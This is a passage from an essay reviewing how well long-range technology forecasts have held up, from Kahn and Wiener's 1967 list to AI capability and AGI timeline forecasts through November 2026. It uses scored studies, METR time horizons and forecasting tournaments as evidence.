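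People made explicit predictions about software agents, the programs in that plan, as well as talking about them. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that any information-based organisation that failed to invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a colleague wrote that the assumptions had been too high. In this case the forecast did rise and fall. The 1996 warning was a bad guide for a company deciding what to buy that year, although language models made such agents practical in the 2020s. A count of articles about agents would have shown the excitement, but not Nwana's prediction or its retraction.

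Attention data are still useful for choosing which forecasts to examine. A researcher could take every technology whose news coverage tripled within a year, whatever became of it later, and collect the dated forecasts published in that year and in quieter ones. This would avoid picking famous failures with hindsight. If forecasters overreact to excitement, the forecasts from the busy years should be too high by a wider margin. If forecasts from busy and quiet years are equally accurate, coverage rose without a rise in overexpectation. None of the tests of Gartner's model described here made that comparison.

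## Scored records of long-range technology forecasts

Since the 1970s, several people have taken a set of old technology forecasts and graded each one against what happened. Unlike counts of news stories, these scores measure accuracy. They range from under 10% to nearly 90%, partly because some fields are easier to forecast than others, and because the graders chose different forecasts and applied different standards.

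### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The most studied forecasts come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that was also the source of the list Kay revisited in 1998. Kahn was a nuclear strategist from RAND who had co-founded the Hudson Institute. One table in the book lists 100 innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". A second lists 25 less likely ones, and a third lists ten "radical possibilities" that Kahn and Wiener did not expect by 2000, or perhaps ever.

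In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities independently graded the 100 forecasts. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong", and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

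Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion rating each innovation very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) concludes that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. Its best evidence is their second table, whose 25 entries they called "substantially less likely" and described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Those odds, from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, mean a chance between 17% and 83%, so each of the first 100 should have had a chance above 83%. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

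Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which a "great likelihood" meant a chance of 65% to 90%. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener would have expected roughly 60 to 85 successes, which is still well above 45.

Another possible defence is that they weren't making predictions. They wrote that the book did not try to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. They called its main scenarios "surprise-free" projections, and explained that such a projection could be the likeliest of a thousand possibilities and still have a chance below 1%. But Muehlhauser thinks these disclaimers apply to the scenarios and not to the list, and the word "likely" in the list's title supports him.

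His other doubts are harder to answer. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations, so the 45% can't show whether Kahn and Wiener had more skill than their contemporaries. Comparing their stated confidence with the results is still enough to show that they were overconfident. Many entries were also vague. The judges disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and least about clear ones such as satellite broadcasts to homes.

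### The field that kept progressing

Albright sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

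Four years earlier, Kay had argued that anyone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. In 1939 people usually crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner. Thirty years later a jet took six hours, and thirty years after that it still did. In electronics the same method would have produced forecasts that were too low. The Hudson Institute expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer because it didn't foresee how small and cheap processors would become. Kay suspected that this one extraordinary sector had led people to exaggerate the speed of change everywhere.

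Extrapolation worked in the field that kept progressing, but a forecaster has to identify that field in advance. Albright thinks forecasters could have done so in 1967, because the technologies behind computing were already becoming cheaper and more capable. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their discoveries kept the trend going.

A long record of improvement did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) invited readers to extrapolate the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 in 1958. Airliners today fly at less than 600. Luu writes that Toffler had "an incredible knack" for declaring a trend important just as it was about to stop. Considering cost would have helped, since supersonic flight made each seat more expensive. But Albright chose his explanation after seeing which field had done best, so it needs to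 be tested on other forecasts.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) provides a partial test. Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and took 81 forecasts from five sets of sources, including a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded the forecasts, which scored an average of 0.76 out of 1. The 38 forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti knew of Albright's result, but the forecasts in their study were made by different people, thirty years after the ones Albright scored.

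Other forecasters wrongly expected everything to advance at the pace of computing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that it was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the rate of increase was falling. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long people can live.

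Kurzweil expected too much even in computing, because he predicted that the rate of growth would rise. Engineers at the time already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop producing the usual gains in speed. The high scores in computing support only the safer method of extending a measured rate of improvement, not the assumption that the rate will rise.

### Expertise, method and horizon

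Older forecasts did about as well as Kahn and Wiener's. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. If forecasters had mainly expected too much change, predictions of no change should have done better.

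Wise also found that general technical expertise helped only slightly and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. Luu concludes the opposite, that deep knowledge of a field distinguished good forecasters, such as the early leaders of Microsoft. But Luu picked these forecasters for their success, so Wise's evidence on this point is less biased.

The largest study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), compared forecasting methods. Muehlhauser commissioned it from the consulting firm Bryce Space and Technology, and Open Philanthropy chose the documents. The firm's researchers took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents about technology, population, energy, the economy and the environment, and managed to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the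 predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without figures | 37 | 41% |
| Computer models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out 15 forecasts that used other methods. Extending measured trends did significantly better than asking experts or writing scenarios, but this is weaker support for trend extrapolation than it looks, because the methods came from different documents about different subjects. A 1964 RAND study full of vague statements supplied 60 of the 61 expert forecasts. One NASA document from the 1970s supplied 28 of the trend forecasts, including 19 of the 38 that succeeded. Without it, the trend method's success rate falls to 37%,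 about the same as that of computer models.

Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better. The figures don't show this for the experts. Her test could only have shown that they did worse than guessing, and the fact that it didn't is not evidence that they did better.

The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. These similar rates don't show that distance is unimportant, because the rule allows more error as the horizon grows. A ten-year forecast can be three years out in either direction, and a thirty-year forecast can be nine. An earlier study by the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), found that shorter forecasts were more accurate. According to Kott and Perconti, its success rate was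 38% to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, under the same 30% rule. Mullins's technology forecasts, all of ten years or more, succeeded 37% of the time. Since the rule was the same, much of the difference probably comes from the choice of documents.

### Too early, or never

Amara's law implies that many failed forecasts are merely early. Mullins's counts allow a rough check of this. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 came true within the allowed time, 96 came true outside it, and 187 had not come true when the researchers checked. Those 187 make up about two thirds of the failures.

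Mullins reports that long-range forecasts were equally likely to be too early and too late. This holds only for events that happened, because the others have no date to compare. Counting the 187 forecasts of events that did not happen would tilt the errors towards expecting too much too soon, although some of those forecasts concerned things like resource shortages rather than progress.

A forecast that misses its deadline may still come true. In 1998 Kay listed effective weight control and battery-powered cars among the Hudson Institute's failed forecasts. Both became common in the 2020s, more than twenty years after the institute's deadline. Human hibernation and artificial moons to light cities have still not arrived. Albright's scale had separate grades for "not yet" and "just wrong", but to choose between them, judges must predict whether the technology will ever arrive.

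Muehlhauser's *Futurism's Track Record* gives his impressions after reading many old predictions. He thinks past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become possible but often expected it too soon, and were poor at predicting which products would sell and how they would change society. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which supports the last point.

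A graded list of predictions leaves out whatever the forecasters failed to mention. Someone who correctly predicts ten inventions scores 100% even if they missed the ten most important inventions of the period. One reader of Muehlhauser's post considered such omissions the worse failure, citing home computers, the web and antibiotics. Kott and Perconti call leaving out unforeseen technologies perhaps the most profound limitation of their own study, because a country can be hurt as badly by a weapon it failed to foresee as by money spent on one that never worked.

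Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, found that only four of the "breakthrough technologies" predicted by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not predicted also passed that mark, and three of them had sales above $100 billion. Funk blames the magazine's emphasis on scientific discoveries as the source of new industries. Sales are a narrow measure of importance, but the result shows that the same forecasters can expect too much of the technologies they notice and too little of the rest.

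### How the grading changes the score

| Grader | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's 100 | Average grade of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435 from 16 documents | Happened near the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | A working system existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Kurzweil's supporters | 147 by Kurzweil | Correct, or a year or two out | 86% |
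| Luu | Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's forecasts | Luu's own judgment | 7% |

The forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed scored about twice as high as those Mullins assessed, largely because the two studies asked different questions. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and an army had it by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the weapon existed by 2020, but Mullins would count it as wrong because 2005 is outside the allowed period of 2013 to 2027. Muehlhauser's 2019 study criticises Mullins's work for treating every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

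Kott and Perconti were also generous in counting a technology if any country had a system that had passed its tests, even if no army had adopted it. They didn't ask whether it was affordable or useful, so their score mainly measures judgments of what was possible. They also scored the same forecasts in two other ways. Counting every forecast that was at least half true gave 81%, and counting those that pointed to a still promising line of research, even if nobody had managed to build the weapon, gave 89%.

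They may have been unfair to the forecasters by rewriting cautious statements, such as that a technology might be available if research went well, as flat predictions that it would be. The list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. One source predicted that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns, and another that they would not. Such pairs pull the average towards a half, whichever forecast proves right.

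The score for the same list of forecasts can depend on who grades it. The futurist Hines judged that 49% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts had clearly come true by 2000, similar to the panel's 45%. He thought another 25% were close, and counting those would have raised the score to 74%. He had expected a score around that level because he and his colleagues had found about 67% of their own forecasts accurate.

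Averaging the judges' grades can also make a forecast fail even though most of them thought it had come true. If five of Albright's eight judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, the average would be 2.4 and the forecast would fail.

Kurzweil's scores differ the most, from 86% by his supporters' count to 7% by Luu's. The supporters counted 115 forecasts as correct and 12 as essentially correct, while Luu checked the list they cited and found few that had come true as stated. Because the forecasts are worded loosely enough to allow both verdicts, neither number reliably measures his skill.

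A forecaster's score depends as much on how hard the predictions were as on how leniently they were judged. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's review, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to account for difficulty. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy and wanted to know whether people should take long-range forecasts about advanced AI seriously. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb Research, a consulting firm, collected predictions from their non-fiction and rated the difficulty of each, from already widely known to prescient.

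Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky found Asimov's successes impressive, Clarke's less impressive and Heinlein's poor, and judged the overall record "fine". Luu judged futurists much more harshly, partly because he was looking for reliable methods, while Karnofsky asked whether forecasters did better than hopeless.

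Individual grades are also open to dispute. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb had marked this as wrong, although the first person reached space in 1961. The grade makes sense only if "space travel" meant travel by ordinary people.

Language models can now do some of this work cheaply. Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* used them to find and grade Asimov's predictions in one newspaper article. Of ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven received the same grade, and where the grades differed, the model's was usually harsher. But one model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, so even the number of predictions counted in a text can vary from one reading to the next.

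Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by writing precise questions and probabilities in advance, as the organisers of a 2022 tournament did for AI and climate technology. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses forecasts of this kind from 1988 and 1997, covering up to 25 years. Specialists predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons better than generalists did, so expertise can help over long periods in at least one subject. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, unlike most new technologies.

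### Why one famous success is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this from a mathematical model and supported it with two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts of inflation and interest rates in the *Wall Street Journal*. However, people often judge a forecaster by a single striking success.

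Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang saying that people who "overreact to signals" are more likely to predict extreme events. They therefore make most of the correct predictions of such events, along with many more wrong ones.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the sales of 1,000 new products follow a bell curve, and a hit is a product that sells more than two standard deviations above the average, which makes about 23 hits. Two forecasters see the same early sign of each product's sales, and half of the variation in these signs is noise. The careful forecaster correctly moves each forecast halfway from the average towards the sign. The other uses the sign itself as the forecast, and so moves twice as far from the average as the evidence warrants.

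| Forecaster | Hits predicted | Correct | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overreacting | 79 | 14 | 1 |

The overreacting forecaster predicts more than half of all hits, while the careful one predicts almost none. A magazine looking for whoever predicted the next big thing would interview the overreacting forecaster, even though that forecaster's average squared error is twice the careful one's and more than four in five of the predicted hits fail.

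In the *Wall Street Journal* data, the analyst who correctly predicted six extreme events, more than any other analyst, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that this analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most of his peers expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

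Denrell and Fang's data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and a critic at Daily Speculations, a website for investors, asked why the study had not used more recent years. The forecasts were of inflation and interest rates a few months ahead, and nobody has repeated the analysis for forecasts of technology. The mechanism should apply there too, since transformative technologies are rare and the early signs are noisy. It would be weaker in a field like computing, where strong evidence of steady improvement would lead even careful forecasters to predict large changes.

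## Forecasts of artificial intelligence from 1956 to 2026

People have been predicting human-level artificial intelligence since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. Famous researchers of the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated how quickly it would progress, and the careful forecasters of 2022 greatly underestimated it.

### The first optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1959 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years away. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take ten years.

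Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced optimistic AI predictions to their original texts and dated the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. The optimists extrapolated from a few programs that did clever things, without a measured trend. Some believed that chess contained the essence of human thought, so mastering it would come close to mastering everything. In 1982 *Fortune* magazine gave the name "first-step fallacy" to seeing a simple program work and concluding that a truly intelligent machine will follow.

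Some of the best-known quotations are less bold in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, unfamiliar problems or dealing with others face to face.

Other scientists were less optimistic. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets about what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked "how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. But he also wrote in 1963 that "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative", because people extrapolate in a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially.

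The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey by Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer. He polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% within 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 respondents and a median answer of 50 years, longer than the median in almost every survey since.

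Michie's survey seems to have offered only five answers, so some people who expected it to take 35 years may have chosen 50. The survey also came after the first disappointments, so it can't show what the same people would have said in 1960. Still, it suggests that the famous quotations were unusually optimistic. The median date, 2022, was too early, but by how much depends on what counts as adult human intelligence.

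After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extended trends in computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

AI had another investment boom in the 1980s, this time in "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Researchers who remembered the earlier hype and its failure doubted that the new success would last, and at a 1984 panel they coined the term "AI winter" to warn of a collapse.

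### Ninety-five dates

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether experts could forecast AI. They used 257 predictions that the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year.

Experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference. They also found no support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

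A forecast date about twenty years away, whatever the year, barely responds to news, so it is not overreaction. Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too far away for anyone to refute during the forecaster's career.

The sample represents the profession poorly, though. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Besides Michie's survey, Grace found only eleven predictions from before 1980 in it.

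Armstrong and Sotala also explained why AI is hard to forecast. People can forecast "grind", meaning progress that comes from more work and money, much better than they can forecast insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, since mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve such a problem. A proof made with AI arrived in November 2026.

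Much of the progress behind that proof came from training larger networks with more computing power, which is closer to grind than to insight. Armstrong and Sotala had warned that arguments from computing power work only if no new insight is necessary, and in 2012 nobody could show that none was. A forecaster who assumed that no new insight was necessary would have done well, partly by luck.

### The 2022 tournament

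The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists and rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to what happened in AI, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

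| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four mistakes are related because all four results depended on how quickly language models would improve. A forecaster who misjudged that would miss on every question. The forecasters made their predictions just before the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a public sensation.

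The same people expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000.

The superforecasters were more accurate on climate and the experts were more accurate on AI. The experts had expected faster progress in both fields, so a general rule of discounting experts' enthusiasm would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

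Individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of their answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. These two simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. This is good evidence for simple methods in general, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

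Participants who did well on the tournament's short-term questions were neither more nor less worried than the rest about disasters by 2100, so the tournament also gave no reason to favor one long-term view over another.

### A trend that forecasters could extend

By 2025, METR's time horizons gave forecasters a measured trend, which the optimists of the 1950s had lacked. METR estimates these horizons from software tasks that both people and AI agents attempt. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports them at success rates of 50% and 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

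*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. It also suggested that the seven-month doubling time might have shortened since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

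Several simple forecasts start from o3's horizon and look 19 months ahead.

| Method | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.8 hours |
| Doubling every seven months, the long-run rate | 12 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days, the rate during 2025 | 36 hours |
| Longest horizon METR measured | up to 27 hours |

The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by more than half, the one from the recent trend was too high by about a third, and the no-change forecast was too low by a factor of about 15. METR had added harder tasks, so the first and last measurements are not strictly comparable.

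The length of a time horizon is also much less certain than the rate at which horizons grow. METR treats the average time people took on a task as exact, although few people attempted each task and some failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That range includes both trend forecasts, and the no-change forecast is far outside it.

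Extending METR's trend line from six years of measurements gave roughly correct predictions of the same measurements for the next year and a half. This is a serious problem for the claim that extrapolating recent success is an error. The optimists of 1957, by contrast, extrapolated from a few demonstrations to every human ability.

Expecting the trend to speed up was riskier. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps he had considered plausible. METR's estimates passed eight hours in early 2026, about half a year after August.

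A forecast of a slowdown also failed, at least at first. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on the training method behind the recent gains. In November horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet arrived.

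In January, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. By March, after a new model's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. That estimate was extremely noisy, and she may have given it too much weight. In November, the longest measured horizon was close to her January median.

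The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public was much more cautious. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

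On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, which already exceeded the public's forecast. For the experts' median to be right, the record could rise by only about 10% more in nearly eight months. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is a 50% horizon, so it doesn't settle whether the median was right, but it makes such a small rise unlikely.

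The panel's longer forecasts also look slow. The median superforecaster expected 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. If the 80% horizon had grown at METR's overall rate from 8 May, it would have passed eight hours in autumn 2026. Superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022, but in 2026 they expected this milestone two years earlier than the experts did, perhaps because they had learned from the tournament.

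### Dates that moved with the news

Most public argument is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but a forecaster's revisions are evidence of how good the forecasts are, because a rational forecaster can't know in advance which way the next revision will go.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers may have been justified in changing their forecasts this much in response to surprising language models, or they may have overreacted. The 69-year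 gap between the two later dates suggests that the forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved to earlier dates over five years. When forecasts are repeatedly revised in the same direction, the usual explanation is that forecasters underreacted at first and are slowly catching up.

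Some well-known forecasters have published several dates for AGI. Nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and two of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. But all the forecasters in this group who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Such reversals are suspicious because beliefs move much more than uncertainty falls, by the measure of belief movement that Augenblick and colleagues applied to markets. Suppose someone gives AGI before 2030 a 50% chance at the start of 2025, 30% at the end of that year and 55% in late 2026. The movement is 0.2² + 0.25², or about 0.10, but the uncertainty has fallen by only 0.0025. One such reversal proves little, though, and these forecasters were all watching the same few models, so their reversals amount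 to little more than a single observation.

The latest revision was large. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected the milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed progress.

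Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been below 4%.

A result that a forecaster thought so unlikely should cause a large revision if the evidence is strong. But METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, and its published report was heavily redacted. The revised dates also depend on how much history the model uses. With the November estimate alone, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Adding an estimate for May, when the effect of AI was only 1.2, moved the date later. Farmer and Lafond's formula likewise implies that a surprise in the latest data distorts a forecast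 most when the forecaster averages over a short period.

The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and gave 2050 as the median date if it did arrive. Together these estimates imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their definitions differ. The panel's definition required AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel had to agree that such AI existed. This difference can't explain most of the gap, so at least one group is badly wrong. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues can be fairly tested at the end of 2027.

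### From tests to work

Time horizons measure performance on software tasks with clear answers. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so companies can train a model by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

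*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two METR tests that required judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

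*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes extrapolating from tests. It compares horizons derived from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google released on AI's success at their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-derived horizon for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, while the figure for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than the benchmark trend implied.

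Real work includes requests that nobody could complete, for example because the necessary data do not exist, and these could explain part of the gap. If 15% of requests are like that, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic, which has released much less data, may be far ahead. His derived horizons are also converted from a general index of test scores rather than measured by METR, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is still too large to ignore.

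Public promises about AI at work have done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists a small number of famous predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The other four failed. They were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

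The list includes only the most prominent predictions, several of them by heads of AI companies with an interest in optimism, and five cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Amodei's prediction about code may have failed because of its timing. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That was about a year later than Amodei predicted, and at a single company that is unusually willing to use AI to write code.

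Extrapolating from test results worked for predicting later test results, but it produced forecasts that were too early when people applied it to offices and hospitals. The same happened with the Picturephone, which worked long before people wanted to pay for it.

### Revenue and borrowing

Investors are betting that AI's useful work will also turn into profit. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

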